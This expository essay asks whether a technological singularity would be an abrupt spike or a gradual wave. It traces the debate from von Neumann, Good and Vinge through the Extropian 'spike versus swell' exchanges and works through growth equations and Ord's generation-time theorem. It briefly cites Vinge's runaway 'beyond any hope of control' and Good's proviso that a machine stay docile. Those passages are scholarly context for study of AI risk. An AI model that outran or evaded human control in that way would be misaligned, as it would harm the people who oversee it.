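# Whether a Technological Singularity Would Be a Sudden Peak or a Gradual Wave That Societies Can Damp

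## What the two pictures claim

The technological singularity is a proposed period in which technological change becomes so fast that earlier expectations of the future no longer hold. Mathematicians first discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. Since the 1990s, most versions have centred on artificial intelligence, because a machine that can design a better machine might speed up every other kind of progress. Some authors also require an intelligence greater than any human's, while others require only that nobody can forecast what comes afterwards.

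Authors also differ on how the change would unfold over time. In the peak picture, the rise is nearly vertical, has no limit that matters to humans, and leaves no time for correction. In the wave picture, change speeds up, reaches a maximum pace and then slows, gradually enough for societies to respond. Few writers hold every part of either picture, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the parts of each as inseparable.

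### Level, rate and feedback

A level is how much of something there is, and a rate is how fast that amount is changing. A library that owns 10,000 books and buys 500 a year has a level of 10,000 and a rate of 500 a year. If it buys 400 books the next year and 300 the year after, its rate falls while its level keeps rising. In the wave picture, the rate rises and subsides, and the level of technology, population or output may settle far above where it began.

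Feedback occurs when the amount of something affects how fast that amount changes. With positive feedback, a larger amount grows faster. Savings of £100 at 10 percent interest earn £10 in the first year and £11 in the second, because the interest earns interest too. With negative feedback, a change slows itself down. Coffee that is 60 degrees warmer than the room might lose 6 degrees in five minutes, but only about 3 degrees in five minutes once it is 30 degrees warmer.

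Growth is exponential when a quantity grows by the same percentage in every period. Something that starts at 1 and doubles each year reaches 1,024 after ten years and a little over a million after twenty. The amount added each year also doubles. An exponential curve never becomes vertical or infinite, because each doubling takes as long as the last. A curve can reach infinity on a particular date only if its percentage growth rises without bound, as in hyperbolic growth. The percentage has to shrink towards zero for a curve to level off, as it does on the S-shaped logistic curve.

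### From an obituary to a forecast

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life. This acceleration appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0.

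Later writers have relied heavily on one sentence that survives only as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann. It gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines. The passage it comes from begins with von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1966), supplied a mechanism. It opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.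 The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument describes a positive feedback loop in which more intelligent machines produce faster growth in machine intelligence. It leaves open how much better each successor would be and how long each round of design would take. If each round took ten years, the loop would still exist, but few people living through it would call it an explosion. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

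In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

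Vinge bases his case for speed on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the real world, only as fast as animals live and die. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would outpace humans by a similar margin, and they could create even more intelligent machines in even less time. Vinge wrote that the outcome might be a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening, the post-human era would already have begun.

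Vinge's account is the best-known version of the peak picture. The comparison with evolution gives a reason to expect thinking to speed up greatly, but it doesn't give a figure in days or months, and Vinge conceded that he could offer only analogies for what follows the awakening. He also described how the process might fail. If engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex systems, hardware performance would level off, and people would have a golden age but no further progress.

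### What the word covers

In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, spent two weeks discussing Vinge's concept of the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson tried, with limited success, to keep the discussion to Vinge's version. He complained that many people saw a big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

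The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims covered by the word "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that somebody will create an intellect well beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can foresee anything after a certain date, except perhaps what follows directly from the laws of physics. Each could be true without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by present standards, but he did not expect a singularity because people would need years to solve the design problems.

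He most wanted to drop the claim that the world after the singularity is unpredictable. If nobody could know anything about that world, no present action would have foreseeable consequences for it, and nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. A belief about forecasting therefore implies a conclusion about policy, often one that nobody has argued for.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish participant, divided the idea differently, according to what happens at the critical time. In a transcension, people change into something wholly different and unknowable. At an inflexion point, progress has been accelerating along a long S-shaped curve and begins to slow. At a prediction wall, events become too strange for anyone to forecast or understand beforehand. Sandberg considered the transcension version the most dangerous, because it is so overwhelming that people start to treat it as destiny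 and feel helpless. His inflexion point is a small-scale version of the wave picture, and it shows that "singularity", a word now associated with runaway growth, could also refer to the moment when growth starts to slow.

In his reply to the list, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and it would bring kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. For planning purposes, he separated a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" and no singularity at all. He still thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely case. The next most likely was no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Hanson answered, with some irritation, that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were evidently not part of his concept. On this reading, a person can accept Vinge's concept of the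 singularity and still expect a gradual wave.

### Spike, swell and surge

A few months earlier on the same list, Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, had called the rival shapes a "spike" and a "swell", and the swell was Sandberg's position. In the summary that Sandberg (1998) quoted in his reply, a spike starts with one person or at most a few, takes days or weeks, and ends with a single superintelligence. A swell starts with much of the research community, or with society as a whole, takes perhaps a decade, and ends with many superintelligences. Sandberg (1998) had argued the day before that no single breakthrough in the past had set off a process that left everyone except its initiator far behind.

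This early contrast concerns both how long the change takes and how many places there are where somebody could slow it. There are many if thousands of laboratories and firms carry the change forward together, but very few if it begins in one room.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick objected to the use of his word "spike" for the instantaneous version. Broderick (1998), in *Spike or Swell*, explained that he had meant the title of his book *The Spike* (1997) only as a memorable synonym for Vinge's term, and that he did not expect a rupture overnight or even within a year. Broderick (2002), in *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, noted that "spike" has one syllable instead of five and that "singularity" means nothing to most people outside mathematics and physics. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: Spike or Swell*, apologised and went back to calling the instantaneous version a "phase change". The philosopher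 Max More later described his own, gradual version as a phase transition, so that term was ambiguous too.

More and Broderick had their best-known exchange in February 2001. More (2001), in *The non-existence of posthumans*, called himself something of a singularity sceptic and said he expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". Broderick (2001), in *That swell spike*, replied that this was a matter of perspective. He had thought of the spike metaphor while sketching technological curves that stay fairly flat for thousands of years and leap upward only in the last few centuries or decades. On a chart that long, what people now experience as a swell is already a spike.

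Broderick was right about the chart, as a simple calculation shows. Something that grows by 2 percent a year, a modest pace, doubles about every 35 years. On a chart one metre wide that covers 10,000 years, the last doubling accounts for half of the curve's height but takes up only the final 3.5 millimetres. On a chart of the same width that covers only the last 35 years, the same growth looks like a gentle ramp. Every exponential curve shows the same contrast, whatever its growth rate, if the longer chart covers enough time.

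His answer therefore concerns the time axis. It does not address the question More's phrase had raised, whether people living through the rise would have time to respond. Broderick knew this and said he was agnostic, because he could not tell how much "the balkiness of the world" would delay each round of improvement. He hoped that from the inside the Spike would feel like a swell "we can surf".

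A year later, More defined his alternative more fully in a published conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He described a "Surge" as a historically brief transition from human to posthuman life in which the rate of change need not approach infinity. People may be at different stages of it at the same time. More thought the most likely date was around the middle of the century and suspected that slow-moving firms and institutions would hold the technology back.

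### Limit, pace and control

Behind the names lie three questions. Does the curve have a limit? How fast is the rise in human terms? Can anyone alter it?

Whether growth has a limit depends on which quantity is measured. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, retold a talk in which Vinge granted that exponential growth within any specific process is bound to saturate, and added that such growth often collapses, as animal populations do. Broderick nevertheless expected the combined curve to keep climbing. When a correspondent objected that a spike suggests a rise followed by an equally quick fall, Broderick (2002) described many S-curves, each levelling off, and a larger curve rising through them all. He did not claim to know whether the larger curve would ever come down. Broderick (2012) traced this uncertainty to a 1952 magazine essay in which the novelist Robert Heinlein drew a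 "curve of human achievement" with four possible continuations.

A model can also build in the absence of a limit from the start. In the conversation with More, Kurzweil assumed that computing power, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that each addition to W is in turn proportional to V. Put together, the two assumptions make knowledge grow in proportion to itself:

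dW/dt = kW, so that W = W₀e^(kt)

Here W₀ is the initial knowledge and k is a constant. Growth is exponential and has no ceiling because the equation contains positive feedback and no term to counteract it. Kurzweil thought his data showed even faster growth, with the doubling time of computing power falling from three years to one over the twentieth century.

Pace means how fast the change happens compared with how fast people can notice it, agree on a response and act. In the 1998 debate, Hanson estimated that if computers came to dominate the economy and total computing power kept growing at its rate of the time, the economy would double about every two years. He doubted that this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. A parliament can pass a law in two years, even if the thing it regulates has doubled in the meantime, but it can't do so in two days.

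Present trends are of limited help with this question. In recent comments on his newsletter, More agreed with a reader that economic growth has shown no sign of speeding up, but pointed out that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth exponential. The lack of acceleration so far is evidence against a steady speed-up but little evidence against a future break, so assessing that prediction requires examining the mechanism that is supposed to cause the break.

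More and Kurzweil had much the same curve in mind but disagreed about whether people could control it. More thought that a war fought with biological weapons, or a culture in revolt against change, could stop or slow a Surge. Kurzweil held that halting technological progress is essentially impossible. He said that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trends, and that legal or ethical obstacles were like stones in a river that the water flows around. But nobody fought the world wars or caused the Depression in order to slow technology down, so his examples show that the trends survive unintended disruption but are little evidence of how they would fare against a determined attempt to stop them.

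An answer to one of the three questions does not settle the other two. A process that doubles every day for ten days and then stops for good has a firm limit, at about a thousand times its starting size, but a safety board that meets monthly could miss all of it. Growth of 2 percent a year, continued forever, has no limit, yet it gives every generation decades to act. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also separates limit from speed, asking how much more capable than humans AI systems can become and how much time and resources it would take to reach that capability.

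The speed of the change does not settle whether people can control it either. Kurzweil's curve takes decades and, in his view, nobody can halt it. Vinge expected a change too fast to steer, and argued that governments could not prevent it even if all of them feared it. Every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever adopts it, he reasoned, so a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. But he also wrote that humans are the initiators and have some freedom to choose the starting conditions. He compared this to standing above an avalanche slope and deciding where to step, though it may not be clear which nudge is right.

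## When growth runs to infinity

The exponential growth in Kurzweil's equation never reaches infinity. A curve that does so on a particular date needs stronger feedback, which economists usually write as a power:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of whatever is growing (such as AI capability), dA/dt is its rate of change, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the level affects the rate. If A doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^r.

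### Three regimes and a date

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, so A grows more slowly than any exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises with A without bound. This is super-exponential growth, and in this equation it always follows a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical at a finite date.

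To find that date, put everything that involves A on one side, which gives A^(−r) dA = k dt. Adding up both sides from the start, when A equals A₀, to time t gives

(A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r)) / (r − 1) = kt

If r is above 1, the power 1 − r is negative, and A^(1−r) shrinks to zero as A grows without bound. The blow-up date is therefore

t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.35 a year. With r = 1, A keeps doubling about every two years but never reaches infinity. With r = 1.5, A reaches infinity after 1/(0.35 × 0.5) years, or about 5.7. With r = 2, it takes about 2.9 years.

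| r | A after 1 year | A after 2.5 years | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.07 | never |
| 1 | 1.42 | 2.40 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 3.16 | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 1.54 | 8.00 | 2.9 years |

Two of the four curves are heading to infinity, but after a year all four are so close that a modest measurement error would hide the differences between them.

With r = 2, the first doubling takes about 17 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Even an endless series of these doublings takes only twice as long as the first, so the curve reaches infinity in about 34 months.

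Any exponent above 1 produces a blow-up date, though the date may be very distant. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and set the other constants to 1, which puts the infinity at time n. He had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce one. In the worked example, an exponent of 1.01 gives a blow-up date 286 years away. Knowing that a process "has a singularity" is therefore little help in judging urgency unless the exponent is also known.

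Two processes can also reach infinity together when neither would do so alone. For example, the number of researchers might grow at a percentage rate proportional to the level of technology, while technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. If either stays fixed, the other grows exponentially. If both change and they start equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is the case r = 2. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, derived a more general version for labour and technology, in which the combination can explode even if technology alone would grow more slowly than an exponential. Someone who measures one process while holding everything else constant could therefore miss the explosion.

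### Super-exponential but never infinite

With a power of A on the right-hand side, everything faster than exponential ends in a vertical line. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replaced kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A) and asked how long the climb takes. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

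t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must stay above zero throughout, since otherwise growth stalls.

The function A log A fails the condition, although it rises faster than A. With dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A squares itself at regular intervals. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion. This double-exponential growth soon overtakes every ordinary exponential, but A is finite on every date because the intervals never get shorter.

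Moravec had reached the same boundary. He found that a growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential with no singularity, and that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Other growth rates lie between these two. Multiplying x log x by log(log x) gives a triple exponential, and multiplying that by log(log(log x)) gives a quadruple one, but none of these reaches infinity in finite time.

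Ord concedes that only a very narrow range of functions falls between exponential and singular growth, but he gives a case in which a process could land there. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers working on better AI, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because colleagues help one another a little. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. He also grants that small losses from duplicated work, or from ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push the process out of this range.

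The blow-up condition depends on the whole path to infinity, so measurements over a limited stretch can't establish that growth is singular unless the observer already knows the form of the equation. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continued, the capability would grow about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite, even though an observer might take the pattern for a hyperbola.

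### The time that one round takes

In a differential equation for growth, every gain feeds back immediately. In AI research the feedback is delayed, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

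Sometimes the delay in a feedback loop is too short to matter. Ord describes a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the feedback howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Listeners often don't notice the steps, and a smooth equation describes the sound well enough. A round of AI development, by contrast, can take months or years.

Whether growth is continuous or comes in steps can determine whether it ever becomes infinite. If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If the gain instead arrives in annual rounds, each adding A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and 3,263,442 after five. This growth is double-exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

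If every round takes a year, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is still finite. This is true whatever function sets the size of the gain. It is also true if the rounds get shorter, as long as their length stays above some minimum greater than zero.

Singular growth becomes possible again if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord writes Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the gain in that round. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

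- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time (the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps)
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, so that the gains do not add up to some fixed maximum (the boundlessness condition)

Both conditions are necessary, since finitely many rounds can add only a finite amount, and infinitely many rounds still leave A bounded if the gains shrink too fast. Together they are sufficient, because A then passes every finite level before the time available for the rounds ends.

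Singular growth does not require the gain per round to grow, and the gain may even shrink. Growth can be faster because each round gains more or because each round takes less time, and by Ord's theorem, singular growth depends almost entirely on how long the rounds take.

Ord illustrates the theorem with two imaginary loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, because its infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round of each takes a year and both start at A = 1, then after about two years A has 620 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. The second loop takes roughly fifty years to reach 70 and a little over a century to reach infinity. People living through both would call the first loop an explosion, even though it has no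 singularity.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with annual rounds, A grows from 42 to 1,806 in one round and to more than three million in the next, so its doubling time falls towards zero while each round still takes a year. A falling doubling time therefore indicates super-exponential growth but does not show whether a singularity will occur. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

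The theorem leaves open whether generation times have a minimum in practice. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero, and the physical work needed to make chips or train models supports his view. If he is right, strong feedback would normally produce growth that is super-exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time, which happens only in a narrow range of cases in the smooth equations.

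### Machines that speed up their own improvement

The best-known model in which each round is shorter than the last is older than Vinge's essay. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once artificial researchers took over the work of making computers cheaper. In Ord's simplified version of the argument, faster computers make the digital researchers faster, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before.

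If the first doubling takes 24 months, the following ones take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. The first five take 46.5 months in total, and the whole infinite series takes 48.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, because a new generation of chips takes at least that long. The first five doublings are unchanged. The sixth takes a month instead of three weeks and finishes at month 47.5, and the seventh finishes at month 48.5. At month 48, when the original model reaches infinity, computing speed has doubled six times and is 64 times its starting value.

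With a one-month floor on the doubling time, computing speed no longer reaches infinity, but it still doubles every month and rises another 4,096-fold in the fifth year alone. Even one month is short, given how long it takes to develop a chip.

Solomonoff's own model was slower and included spending. In it, the combined community of human and artificial computer scientists grew in proportion to annual spending on AI and to the computing power that a dollar buys. That computing power doubled every four years at first, and faster as the community grew. If one year's spending at the starting price could buy machines equal to the entire human community, the model reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

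In the model, cutting spending a hundredfold makes the blow-up take less than five times as long to arrive, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper and a small budget buys more each year. Restricting funds may therefore be a weak way to slow such a process, although this holds only if the price of computing keeps falling at the pace the model assumes.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, derived infinite growth from knowledge instead of money. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed by a fixed factor. While humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed rises exponentially, as it did under Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing power doubling at regular intervals. If computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, the curve becomes a hyperbola. Moravec noted that part of this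 curve might be mistaken for an exponential.

He also called his central assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. When he weakened the assumption, the singularity was hard to eliminate. It still occurred if computing power grew with the square of knowledge, but not if the two grew in proportion.

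In an email that Robin Hanson quoted in November 1999, Hal Finney disputed the other half of the model. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people causes losses. He accepted the mathematics, having recently presented similar equations himself. His objection concerns the exponent. If it falls from slightly above 1 to slightly below, growth changes from hyperbolic to slower than exponential.

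The change of regime may also come after a long, uneventful period. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumed that human engineers, whose ability stays constant, improve AI exponentially until it matches them. AI then takes over the engineering, and r jumps from 1 to 2. He set human ability at 100 times that of existing machines, a very rough guess based on processing speed, and assumed that machine performance doubles every 18 months. Under these assumptions, AI matches human ability in about ten years and reaches infinity a little over two years later.

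In that model, ten years of data fit a plain exponential perfectly and give no sign of what follows. This illustrates More's point that a steady trend is weak evidence against a future break. Kendiukhov expects a real transition to be less abrupt, because AI would become useful to AI engineers before it equalled them. A slight upward bend might be visible beforehand.

### What the infinity stands for

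Hardly anyone who uses these models believes that growth will actually become infinite. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. One is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the final moments of a collapsing universe.

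Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", rejected the idea of a mathematical singularity. According to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), he derived formulas with possible hyperbolic growth in an appendix to his 2005 book but dismissed them because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter". He expected double-exponential growth instead. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, he defended this view by saying that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users is proportional to n log n.

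Sandberg found a weakness in Kurzweil's model, which lets the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially regardless of how knowledge grows. If more knowledge also increases those resources by making the economy richer, the feedback becomes stronger and growth again runs to infinity. Kurzweil left this effect out because he thought infinite knowledge impossible. That is a good reason to expect an equation that includes it to fail at some point, but a poor reason to use an equation with slower growth for the years before then.

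Sandberg cites economists who made the same choice on principle. They accepted a model of knowledge only if knowledge stays finite at every future date and does not start from nothing at some past date. Only r = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that a simplified model need not hold for all time. Physicists use theories of gravity that contain singularities, and they treat a singularity as a sign that the theory stops applying there.

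Most growth modellers read t* in this way. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and his only evidence that they would find more was their past success. Hüsler and Sornette treat t* as the sign of a change of regime, around which new mechanisms take over. On this view, something the model omits must become important before t*. It could be a war, a shortage, a law or a physical limit, but the equation does not identify which.

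Ord, like Sandberg, argues that hyperbolic models can be useful even if they eventually stop fitting. Exponential equations, for example, are still useful for describing the early growth of populations that later level off. If capability levels off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola might describe most of the increase, even though it fits for only a short time.

The generation time limits how much of the climb the hyperbola can describe, as the worked example shows. Suppose a round of improvement takes at least a month and no round more than doubles A. The hyperbola then stops fitting once it requires doublings in less than a month. With k at 0.35 and r = 2, this happens when A has grown only 17-fold, after about 2.7 years. With r = 1.5, it happens at about 400-fold, after 5.4 years. With r = 1.1, the curve can fit until A has grown 40-trillion-fold, which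 takes 27 years. Under these assumptions, slow hyperbolas hold over the most orders of magnitude, and they give societies decades to react. A steep hyperbola could hold over as wide a range only if rounds became extremely short or single rounds brought enormous gains.

Growth can stay fast after it stops being hyperbolic. In all three cases, A is doubling every month when the model fails, and it can keep doubling at that rate until something else stops it.

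In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that there was no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity and that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but thought the real question was whether the economy could grow by 10 or even 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity whatever the equation behind it.

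A sudden peak does not require infinite growth. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, expected growth "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" but still mathematically finite. Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and instead projected that the scientific community would become a hundred times as productive within about eleven years. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers arriving in a single year.

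If generation times have a minimum, a literal singularity is therefore impossible, though growth could still rise steeply to a finite level. The danger Ord has in mind doesn't even require super-exponential growth. If AI made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A parliament that took two years to pass a law would then be regulating a technology that had advanced by twenty years of progress at that pace.

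## When growth rises and subsides

Growth that starts out exponential usually meets something that slows it, and the logistic curve is the simplest description of how. It adds one factor to the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

A is again the level, k sets the early growth rate, and K is a ceiling. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. Ord writes the same equation as exponential growth, kA, minus a second term, kA²/K, which is too small to notice at first but eventually cancels the growth completely.

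The rate of change is proportional to the product of the current level, A, and the room that remains, K − A. These two add up to K, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when they are equal, so the rate peaks when A is half of K. Plotted against time, the level forms an S-shaped curve and the rate forms a bell-shaped wave.

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.35 a year and K is 1,000.

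| Year | Exponential level | Logistic level | Logistic rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 33.1 | 32.1 | 11 |
| 15 | 191 | 160 | 47 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 523 | 87 |
| 25 | 6,311 | 863 | 41 |
| 30 | 36,316 | 973 | 9 |

The rate is at its greatest just before year 20, when the level passes 500.

### Three meanings of "subside"

Growth can subside in three senses. A library that buys fewer books each year grows more slowly, one that stops buying stays the same size, and one that sells books off shrinks.

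On the logistic curve, growth starts to slow around year 20, but the level still almost doubles after that. By year 35 the level has nearly stopped rising, and it never falls. Modeling a fall requires a different equation, in which something destroys what growth has built up, as when a herd strips its pasture and starves.

A society worried about technology has reason to ask which of these a forecast predicts. If the problem is speed, for instance because workers have too little time to retrain, it begins to ease when growth starts to slow. Slower growth doesn't solve problems caused by what the technology can do, because half of the eventual capability is still to come when the slowdown begins.

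### What early data can reveal

After ten years, the exponential in the table is at 33.1 and the logistic is at 32.1. Half the time to the turn has passed, yet an observer whose measurements were off by 5 percent could not tell the curves apart. The height of the ceiling is even harder to detect, because raising K from 1,000 to 10,000 would only change the logistic value after ten years from 32.1 to 33.0.

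Raising the ceiling K tenfold delays the turn by only 6.6 years, because that is how long this curve takes to grow tenfold. Two forecasters who disagree by a factor of a thousand about a technology's limits may therefore disagree by only twenty years about when it slows down.

Early data do show how long the turn will last once it arrives. A logistic curve's climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling takes about 6.3 times its early doubling time, however high the ceiling is. At the growth rate in the table, the climb takes 12.6 years. If the level doubled every month, the climb would take a little over six months.

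Stronger feedback makes the turn more abrupt. Ord suggests subtracting a similar term from faster growth laws so that they level off as well. With r = 2, the earlier equation reaches infinity after 2.9 years. If the extra term makes it level off at 1,000 instead, A rises from 100 to 900 in eleven days. The growth rate still rises and falls, but people living through it would have no time to respond, so a wave that societies can damp requires more than a ceiling.

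### Whether any point on the curve is special

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that an exponential curve has no special point. The stretch that looks vertical depends on how the chart is drawn, as with the spike on Broderick's long chart, and it moves whenever the end date does. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same kind of chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kelly called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back on exponential growth.

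Part of Kelly's evidence was a chart by Kurzweil on which major events in biological and technological history come closer together towards the present. The chart stopped about thirty years before Kelly's essay. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the present day, the singularity appeared to be happening already.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, rejected Drum's extension because a line cannot validly continue on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects do not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the consequences were far greater.

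Kurzweil's example is persuasive, but its special point depends on facts about the world, such as how many people own a computer, and nobody could find it from the curve alone. Kelly's argument also holds only while growth is exponential. A logistic curve has a special point at half its ceiling, and a hyperbola has one at the date when it goes to infinity. To apply Kelly's argument to the future of AI, somebody would have to show that growth is exponential and will stay so, and early data cannot establish that.

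Kelly also claimed that people inside a great transition don't notice it. He suggested that the people who acquired language did so gradually, without any sense of a break. In comments on a more recent essay of his, a reader objected that a transition happens when the rules of coordination change, however smooth the underlying curve. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated such transitions with an intelligence explosion, and wrote that one could come "any day now".

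The choice of measure can also create a singularity. Ord's example is a machine's average time between failures. A machine that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails once in every 100, and one that gets 99.99 percent right fails once in every 10,000. As reliability approaches 100 percent, the average time between failures goes to infinity, so progress that levels off when measured by reliability has a singularity when measured by time between failures. Ord warns that a widely used measure of AI progress, the length of task that AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like time between failures. It could go to infinity while a system still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test.

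### Modis and the midpoint of history

Historical milestones like those on Kurzweil's chart have also served as evidence that the fastest change is already over. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected thirteen lists of turning points from sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He grouped their 302 dates into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

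To turn dates into amounts, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

A milestone followed by a gap of 25 years therefore counts for twice as much as one followed by a gap of 50. Modis does not measure complexity in any other way, so he has found only that milestones have come closer and closer together in time. He asks whether this will continue.

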